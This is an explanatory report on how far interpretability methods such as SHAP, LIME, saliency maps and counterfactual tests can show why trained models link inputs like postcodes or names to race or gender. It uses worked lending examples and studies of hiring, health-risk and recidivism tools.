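# The limits of interpretability in explaining why a learned model links inputs to social categories

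## The questions an explanation has to answer

Interpretability research develops methods for explaining what machine-learning models do. A learned model is a program whose internal numbers come from training on example data. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not usually choose the final values of those numbers. Such models now screen job applicants, score loan applications and read X-rays, and their outputs often vary with social categories such as race, gender, age or religion. A social category is a protected attribute where law or policy forbids treating people differently because of it. To find out why a model's outputs vary with social categories, researchers mostly use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after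 training. These explanations are limited in what they can establish about a social category, and the limits differ by method.

A well-known early case is Amazon's recruiting software. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. From 2014 an Amazon team built software to score job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. It made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms, using résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming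 skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in some other discriminatory way. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified candidates, with results close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

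The word "executed" is much harder to catch than "women's", which has an obvious link to gender. Both are proxies, inputs that are not the protected attribute but carry information about it, as a postcode or a college can. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the word "proxy". "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what the model does with it. The first can be true while the second is false. Even if the protected attribute is withheld, a model can often reconstruct it from the other inputs. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) notes that removing the attribute can even increase the influence of the features that correlate with it.

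### A lending model small enough to check by hand

Suppose that every loan applicant belongs to a group, a, and lives in a postcode, z, each coded as 0 or 1. Out of every 100 applicants, 45 have a = 1 and z = 1, 45 have a = 0 and z = 0, and the two mixed cases have 5 each, so a equals z for 90% of applicants. The model receives only z, not a, and approves an application exactly when z = 1. It therefore approves 45 of the 50 people in group 1 (90%) and 5 of the 50 in group 0 (10%).

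This model is one short rule with no hidden workings. Some attribution methods even assign *a* part of the credit for the decision. People can still disagree about why the model links postcode to group, so part of the difficulty must lie in the question.

### Five questions in one "why"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question. Following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, it treats a why-question as a yes-or-no question with "why" in front, so that whoever asks it already assumes the answer "yes". Anyone who asks "why does the model link this input to that group?" assumes that there is a link. But "link" can mean several things, and the one sentence runs at least five questions together:

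1. Do the model's outputs differ by group?
2. Does the model hold information about the group?
3. Does the model use that information?
4. Where in the training data did the link come from?
5. Is the category itself the cause?

A measured difference in outputs or errors between groups is a disparity, whatever its cause. Comparing the groups is enough to answer question 1, without any explanation method, but the answer depends on how finely the data are divided. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million real job applications. Models from one vendor, pymetrics, had scored them from the way applicants played online games. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant,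 so the vendor passes in aggregate. When each position is tested separately, 10.62% of them fail for Black applicants. That is probably an undercount, because most applicants did not report their race. These gaps arose even though the games contain no overt demographic information and the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model. It is impossible to tell from the selection rates alone which features of play produced the gaps.

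Question 2 is about what someone could work out from the model's inputs or its internals. Tschantz calls the input side of this "capacity", meaning how accurately a proxy can recreate its target. In the lending example, a person who knows only z can guess a correctly nine times in ten. Some capacity is easy to find, though. Tschantz remarks that almost any two interesting variables are correlated to some degree, and that the size of the correlation depends on the population. For example, a correlation might be absent across the world, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. In a neural network, the information may also be in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally for a given input. Researchers look for it with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as patient race from the activations, and with sparse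 autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few units that people can try to label.

Holding information is no proof of using it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, count an input as influential if changing it, with every other input held fixed, can change the output. They illustrate the difficulty with four imaginary banks:

- One bank decides by race outright.
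- Another decides by whether a postcode is mostly white.
- A third approves a set of postcodes that has nothing to do with race.
- A fourth favours white postcodes but disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and would probably decline.

At the third and fourth banks, approval has no association with race. The fourth bank's procedure nevertheless contains a step that predicts race and feeds into the decision, while the third bank's does not. An auditor who compares approval rates would clear both. Datta and colleagues conclude that the auditor has to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

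Several kinds of methods address question 3. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributes to an output, and saliency maps do the same for the pixels of an image. Ablation and steering remove or strengthen an internal component to see whether the output changes. Researchers can also compare a model's outputs on counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in a cue to a social category, or prompt a language model to explain its output.

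The counterfactual pair is the easiest of these to follow. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the rate of "yes" answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for the White names. Several of the 13 later models favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed no significant gap. Because only the name differed within each pair, the name caused these gaps. They are bias in the sense of a systematic shift in outputs with a social category or its cues, which may or may not be unfair.

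Flipping z in the lending model flips the decision, so the model certainly uses the postcode, but this doesn't show whether it uses the postcode as a stand-in for the group. Tschantz gives the example of a test for the sickle-cell allele, which correlates with race. A model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia will use the test, yet it would be odd to say that it uses the test as a proxy for race. The distinction seems to depend on whether the model relies on the input *because* the input predicts the group, which Tschantz calls "capacity induced" use.

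That leads back to training, and to question 4. Suppose one lender trains its model on records of who repaid, and repayment happened to depend only on postcode, perhaps because a large employer had closed in one of them. A second lender trains on the decisions of its former staff, who approved people by group, but deletes a from the data first. The best rule for both is to approve when z = 1, which for the second lender reproduces the old decisions 90% of the time. The two finished models are identical, so examining a model can't reveal which lender made it. If both lenders retrain with a in the data, the first lender's model still uses z, while the second lender's switches to a.

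Methods that trace outputs back to training examples address question 4, but they need access to the training data or a good substitute. Without either, people tend to guess. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap reversed between 2023 and 2024 because of changes in post-training, the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. This is reasonable, but their experiment cannot test it because it varies the names on the profiles and not the training. The Amazon account also leaves the cause unclear. A model trained on ten years of résumés mostly from men could learn to penalise "women's" because few successful candidates had used the word, or because managers had turned down the women who did, and these causes would need different fixes.

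Question 5 concerns causes outside the model. In the lending example, changing the value of a in an applicant's file does not affect the decision, because a is not an input to the model. Whether belonging to group 0 caused the refusal depends on how people in group 0 came to live where they do. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) requires a proxy to be downstream of the protected attribute in a causal diagram, as a name or the language spoken at home might be. Tschantz finds this too narrow, because an employer might use willingness to gather shopping carts as a proxy for low healthcare costs, although neither causes the other and both result from good health.

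No explanation method can answer question 5 by itself. Answering it also requires a causal account of the world outside the model, and scholars disagree over whether race can be a cause at all. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that a related limit applies to explanations. Observational data cannot show whether a model would reason about people in the same way if their protected attribute were different without causal assumptions, because that question is about an intervention.

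Which of the five questions matters most depends on who is asking. Zednik gives the example of a loan-risk system, where the bank's staff, the applicant, the engineers and the regulator each need to know different things. US discrimination law makes similar distinctions. As Datta and colleagues describe it, a claim of disparate impact starts from a difference in outcomes (question 1) and must then link that difference to the use of a correlated attribute without a business necessity that justifies it. A claim of disparate treatment concerns intentional, direct use of the protected attribute. These distinctions matter in practice. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

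### Faithful answers and plausible ones

An explanation can address the right question and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties: an explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

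Showing that explanations help users make better decisions is weak evidence that they describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

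Matching the model's outputs is not enough either. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe the computation. Similarly, the rule "approve group 1, refuse group 0" agrees with the lending model for 90% of applicants, although the model contains no such rule.

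Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They would rather grade explanations by how faithful they are, but there is no agreed scale for doing so. People cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these tests can vary with the task and the model, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

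## Why a trained model does not show its reasons

Amazon's hiring model acquired its rule against the word "women's" through training, so nobody had to write it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to a set of known answers, called labels. Each training example pairs some inputs with a label. For a hiring model, the inputs might be a résumé and the label might be whether the company hired that person. A formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The training program starts with arbitrary parameters, works out which small changes would lower the loss, makes them, and repeats this many thousands of times.

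In an invented set of 1,000 résumés, 900 lack the word "women's" and 100 contain it. The company hired 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that ignores the word does best by predicting a 28% chance for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.2016. A model that predicts 30% for the first group and 10% for the second has an error of 0.198. Training pushes the parameters towards the second model's predictions, even though they reduce the error by less than 2%.

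The loss only compares predictions with labels, so the improvement is the same whatever caused the 10%. The cause may be biased managers, but it may also be a skewed sample, for example if most of the 100 résumés went to a department that was hardly hiring. Or the label may be a poor one, since a company doesn't always hire the people who would do the job best.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers wanted the model to learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already thought were cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the picture. The most accurate model for those pictures therefore had to use the ink.

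### A health score trained on cost

A badly chosen label is harder to notice than a shortcut that people can spot by looking at the pictures. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term label bias for cases where developers cannot observe the outcome they care about and train on a stand-in that differs from it systematically, such as arrests for crimes or medical spending for medical need.

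In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial risk score. US health systems use such scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the developers had left race out. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

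At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

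However, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this difference to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to causes connected with race itself, such as discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

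To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted:

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

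If an auditor had asked for a list of the original model's most important inputs, past costs would almost certainly have been near the top, because last year's spending is a good guide to next year's. Race could not have appeared, because it was not an input. The disparity came from the label, which was not an input either, so even an accurate list could have missed the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the model's inputs, its label and separate records of how ill the patients were.

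The choice of inputs can still reduce or worsen label bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used the 128 that remained after the researchers removed past spending and demographic details. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. The comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending, because the researchers removed the demographic details at the same time.

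### Parameters without names

An auditor with a complete copy of a model can look up every parameter, but in most models the parameters have no individual meaning. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, built two models from 1,000 German credit records. One was a points system, which gives the applicant points for each input and approves the loan if the total passes a threshold. The other was a small neural network with two layers of ten units each. Both separated good credit risks from bad ones with an AUC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With six inputs, a points system of this kind needs seven parameters (six weights and the threshold), while a network of that shape needs 191.

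The network is also harder to read for a reason that has nothing to do with size. With a single layer of N units, the output for an input x is

f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + θ₂σ(w₂·x) + … + θ_Nσ(w_N·x)

Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own and adds up the results to get w·x. The function σ turns negative totals into zero, and θ sets how much the unit counts towards the output. A postcode used as an input enters all N terms. Its effect depends on which totals are above zero, and that depends on everything else in the applicant's file, so no single number in the network is the weight of the postcode. Deeper networks repeat this process, passing the outputs of each layer to the next. The larger version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has 340 million parameters. Some units in such networks may have a meaning people can recognise, but the loss does not require it.

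### Cues that replace one another

If nobody can read the link from the parameters, deleting the inputs that could carry it is a poor alternative, because different inputs can reveal the same social category. A postcode is one such cue, but a person's choice of words can also reveal a good deal about their upbringing or gender, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*.

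Several weak cues can together identify a person's group accurately. If two groups are equal in size and each of nine inputs points to the right group 75% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of the nine will be right 95% of the time. Removing one input lowers this only to 93%, and three inputs alone still give 84%. Real cues are rarely independent, so the exact figures would differ, but an auditor who removes the most suspicious input should expect the rest to make up much of the loss. It may not even be possible to list the cues in images such as chest X-rays, from which models can recognise a patient's race.

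Deleting all data that carries a trace of the category is rarely practical either. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that advises judges on parole. Its developers could remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number may itself reflect biased policing. It may also reflect plea bargaining, because defendants who plead guilty are more likely to get a reduced sentence than those who argue they are innocent. Developers may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping data they know to be biased.

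When inputs overlap, chance also partly determines which ones a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues showed this with genetic scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Genetic variants come in clusters so closely correlated that a score normally includes only one variant from each. The researchers built 1,000 scores using different variants from the same clusters and data from mostly British people. All 1,000 performed comparably on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. A score's performance in the first group was only weakly correlated with its performance in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135).

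### Equally accurate models that work differently

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which resembles the training data but is kept aside for testing. They tested this on BERT by training it five times on the same text and changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. They then adapted each copy 20 times to particular tasks, again with different seeds.

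One task was to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. The researchers then used sentences in which a pronoun could refer either to someone named by their profession or to someone else, and measured how much the answer shifted with the pronoun's gender. The correlation between this shift and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. In a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models were not clearly more or less reliant on gender, so a model could do the task well without a strong stereotype.

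This variation between models makes it harder to say where a link came from. All 100 models for each task learned from the same data, so the data cannot explain why one relied on gender more than another. The random seed explains part of the difference, and no one chose the seed for a reason. A finding about one trained model may therefore not hold for the next version, even if the developers change nothing else. For the same reason, an input's rank in a list of important features can change when the model is retrained.

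The problem does not seem to be confined to BERT, which is small by current standards. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a mathematical result that some multiplicity is inevitable when the training data are finite, and evidence that adding selection criteria does not remove it in deep networks.

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes two ways in which equally accurate models can differ. Under predictive multiplicity, the models give different answers for the same person, so whether someone gets a loan may depend on which model the bank happened to pick. Under procedural multiplicity, the models reach their answers differently, even if the answers agree. The paper's example is a pair of credit models that make identical predictions, where the explanation for one refers to gender and the other to income and tax payments.

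Models with different weights can still make similar predictions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied models that predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia will reoffend. They found many similarly accurate scoring formulas with different weights, but the formulas agreed about individual prisoners far more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. This agreement is reassuring for a prisoner who worries about an arbitrary decision, but less helpful to one who asks for the reason, because several formulas can give the same answer for different reasons.

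Black and colleagues also see an opportunity in multiplicity, because a developer who has many equally accurate models can choose the least discriminatory one. But *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this promise unfulfilled in a healthcare case study, partly because structural biases make every equally good model treat some qualified people as risky. Label bias can have this effect. If the label understates how ill a group is, any model that fits the label closely will too.

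### The case for readable models

Rudin proposes replacing opaque models in high-stakes decisions with models built to be readable from the start. A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation, which might be unfaithful to it. Rudin also denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, and the two German credit models are consistent with that claim. Multiplicity also supports the proposal, because if a great many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

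There is some evidence that readable models are also more useful to the people they affect. John-Mathews asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group of 100 got no explanation, a second saw the points system, and a third saw a feature attribution for the neural network. The last group learned how far they would have to change the amount or length of the loan for the network to approve it. Everyone then answered two questions about how to improve a new application. The average number of correct answers was 0.49 with no explanation, 0.55 with the feature attribution, 1.05 with the suggested changes and 1.36 with the points system. People who saw the feature attribution felt better able to improve their application than those with no explanation, but their answers were hardly better. On two other questions, about whether particular inputs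 had counted for or against them, people who saw the feature attribution did slightly better than those who saw the points system. These results are preliminary and come from a single loan application.

One of the correct answers was that asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 would *improve* the chance of approval. Someone could work out this useful fact from the points table, but the table does not show why larger loans did better in the German records. Perhaps they really were safer, or perhaps the bank had checked applicants for them more carefully.

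A readable formula can also contain a disparity that nobody can explain by reading it. RisCanvi, the tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009, is a logistic regression that weights its 43 inputs and adds them up. According to Singh and Castillo, external audits still found that, among people who did not reoffend, it flagged Spanish nationals and foreigners at significantly different rates. In their own replacement models, Singh and Castillo allowed only weights that fit the expectations of prison staff, so that signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. This sensible safeguard means that the direction of a weight in these models was partly the developers' decision rather than purely a finding from the data.

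The weight a model gives an input does not show what that input stands for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. These are not relevant to strokes but are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

With a postcode, the weight can even point the wrong way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse a simple model of arrests in which police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Arrests depend on both a person's behaviour and the level of policing where they live. Suppose that where people live has no effect on how often they offend, that each of the remaining connections has a strength of 0.4, and that every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear formulas are then approximately:

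- future arrests = 0.08 × past arrests + 0.37 × neighbourhood policing
- future offending = 0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × neighbourhood policing

The weight on neighbourhood is positive in the first formula because heavier policing leads to more arrests. It is negative in the second because, of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences. A court that wants to predict offending but has only arrest data to train on will get the first formula. Anyone can see from the 0.37 that living in a heavily policed area raises the score. To see that it should lower the score, they would have to know how the police patrol different neighbourhoods, which the formula does not show.

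## Feature attribution scores and correlated inputs

Neural networks and large sets of decision trees don't have a single weight for each input, as a linear formula does, though people easily misread even those weights. Feature attribution methods are meant to compensate for this after training by giving each input feature a score for its share in a particular output. An auditor who suspects that a lending model relies on postcodes can look up the postcode's score for one applicant, or average its absolute value over many.

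### LIME and saliency maps

One way to get such scores is to imitate the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, in 2016. To explain the output for a loan application x, LIME makes many altered copies of the application by changing inputs at random, and runs the model f on each copy. It then searches for a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that minimises

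Σ π(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))² + a penalty for using many inputs

The sum runs over the altered copies x′. The factor π(x′) is larger for copies closer to x, so g has to match f best near x. The weights in g are the scores. LIME makes the copies by deleting words from a text or hiding patches of an image.

Gradient methods need no copies, but they need access to the inside of the model. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. A basic saliency map is a heat map of this rate for every pixel of an image. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients at a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions instead of single pixels.

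The results depend on how far from the original case the method tests the model. Suppose a model's score for a loan applicant depends only on income. The score is 0 up to $20,000, rises in a straight line to 1 at $30,000, and stays at 1 above that. For an applicant who earns $40,000, the gradient is 0, because slightly more or less income would not change the score. LIME also gives income a weight of 0 if the altered copies all have incomes within $5,000 of the original, but a positive weight if their incomes range from $10,000 to $70,000.

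Integrated gradients (Sundararajan et al., 2017) compares the case x with a chosen baseline x′. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the result by the distance. From a baseline of $10,000, the gradient is 0.1 per $1,000 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so income gets a score of 30 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 1. From a baseline of $35,000, it gets 0. Both scores are correct, because the applicant's income improves the result compared with an income of $10,000 but not compared with one of $35,000.

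Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this type depends on such a choice, and that researchers should report the choice along with the scores. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

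### SHAP and the inputs it leaves out

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In SHAP, the inputs take the place of the people and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are known. Starting from nothing, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. With n inputs, the score for input j is

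φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not contain j. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and the second is what j adds at that point. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software often has to estimate the result.

The scores always add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking axioms, which is part of SHAP's appeal. However, those axioms only cover how to divide v among the inputs. They leave open how to turn a model into v, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

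Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value. The interventional version draws missing values from the data without regard to the known inputs. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the known inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent of each other, and a proxy is not independent of the protected attribute it stands in for.

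The lending model from the start of the report shows the difference. It approves an application when the postcode z is 1, and z matches the applicant's group a in 90% of cases. Suppose that the lender now adds a to the list of inputs, but the model goes on ignoring it. For an applicant with a = 1 and z = 1, the output is 1 (approval) and the average output is 0.5, so the two scores have to share out 0.5. The expected outputs are:

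| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| z = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row differs. If a = 1 is known, the interventional version still draws z from all applicants, half of whom have z = 1. The conditional version draws it from members of group 1, of whom 90% have z = 1. There are two possible orders, so each score is the average of two changes:

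- Interventional score for a: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- Interventional score for z: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- Conditional score for a: ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2
- Conditional score for z: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3

The interventional scores correctly show that the model does not use the group recorded in the applicant's file, since changing it would not affect the decision. The group is still informative, as the conditional scores show, because anyone who learned it would raise their estimate of the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.9. Neither pair of scores shows whether the model relies on the postcode *because* it predicts the group, since the scores would be the same whether the lender had trained the model on repayment records or on past decisions.

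### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version makes sense for explaining a model. Their main example has the same structure as the lending model, except that the two inputs always match. The input the model ignores gets a conditional score of 0.25, half of the total. They consider this plainly wrong, because a method for finding relevant inputs should give a score of zero to any input the model never uses.

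Their wider causal argument separates the facts about a person from the values typed into the program. The typed values cause the output, however group and postcode are causally related in the world. Changing one typed value leaves the others as they were, so the comparison should sample the others independently of it. Interventional scores therefore have a causal meaning, but only within the program. The scores do not show whether a person's group affected where they live.

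Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then used the interventional version as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is right and the conditional definition is wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by following the definition more closely. The question still causes confusion. For example, the 2026 survey by Popoola and Sheppard gives the formula in its conditional form.

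The lending example supports Janzing and colleagues on one point that matters to an auditor: conditional scores may not show which input a model uses. If the model had used the group and ignored the postcode, the scores would have been 0.3 for a and 0.2 for z, close to the 0.2 and 0.3 for the model that uses the postcode. If the two inputs always matched, both models would score 0.25 for each input, and an auditor could not use conditional scores to distinguish a bank that decides by race from one that decides by postcode.

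The interventional version can distinguish them, but only by running the model on combinations that do not occur in the data. This is harmless when the model is one short rule. With a more complicated model, it can require a prediction for a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows how this forces a model to extrapolate to inputs for which it had little or no training data. The scores then partly reflect the model's predictions for these unrealistic cases.

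Chen and colleagues think that both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". They support this with one experiment for each version.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on the lending site LendingClub would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by score and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. The experiment illustrates what interventional scores mean, but it could hardly have favoured the other version. In a linear formula, an input's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the log odds change when someone sets that input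 to the average.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They trained a Lasso model, a type of linear model that tends to keep one input from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave some credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the ones the model kept. The researchers used the model here only to learn about the genes.

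A regulator auditing for discrimination usually wants to know about the model, which favours interventional scores. But if the lender has removed the protected attribute, its interventional score can only be zero, and this is when proxies matter most. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the features being scored, it received a nonzero conditional score because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use. An auditor could score race in the same way.

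This would detect an association between race and the outputs, but simply comparing approval rates would often do that too, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can find proxies. It would also flag harmless cases such as the sickle-cell test. The scores also depend on which inputs are listed. In the lending example, z has a conditional score of 0.5 when it is the only input listed and 0.3 when a is listed too, although the model and the applicant are the same. A lender could make a suspicious postcode look less important by listing more columns correlated with it.

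Shapley Flow avoids choosing between correlated inputs by giving credit to the arrows of a causal diagram instead of to the inputs. It could show how much a person's group affects an approval decision through their postcode. However, someone has to supply the diagram, which requires first answering the questions about the world that the scores were supposed to help answer.

### A score of zero

If a model ignores an input, the interventional score of that input is zero. The converse does not hold, so a zero score for the protected attribute is not enough to clear a model.

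*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a small counterexample in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it is 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for the rest. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone determines the prediction, because changing the student's home or subject would not alter it as long as the student stays on the honours programme.

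If all combinations of inputs are equally common, the average prediction is 1.42. The SHAP scores for this student are then 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for the subject. Honours status gets zero because its effects cancel out. Learning it first lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 1, and learning it after the urban home lowers it from 1.67 to 1. But once the subject, science, is known, learning honours status raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Because the inputs are independent here, both versions of SHAP give the same scores, and correlation does not cause the zero.

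The article concludes that SHAP scores can mislead people about which inputs matter. A defender could reply that the scores correctly explain how this prediction came to differ from the average, but few people will read a bar chart of SHAP scores that way. If honours status were a protected attribute, an auditor who looked only at this student would find a score of zero for the one input that decided the case. Averaging the absolute values of the scores over many students would reveal that input's influence, because the effects do not cancel for everyone.

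### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Both versions of SHAP describe one trained model, so their scores can change when developers retrain it, as they regularly do. Suppose the lender trains on repayment records that include the group. Everyone with a = z = 1 repaid, nobody with a = z = 0 did, and half did in the mixed cases. "Approve when z = 1" and "approve when a = 1" are then equally accurate, so chance may determine which rule training produces. For an applicant with a = z = 1, the interventional scores for a and z are 0 and 0.5 under the first rule, and 0.5 and 0 under the second. The conditional scores also swap, from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.2.

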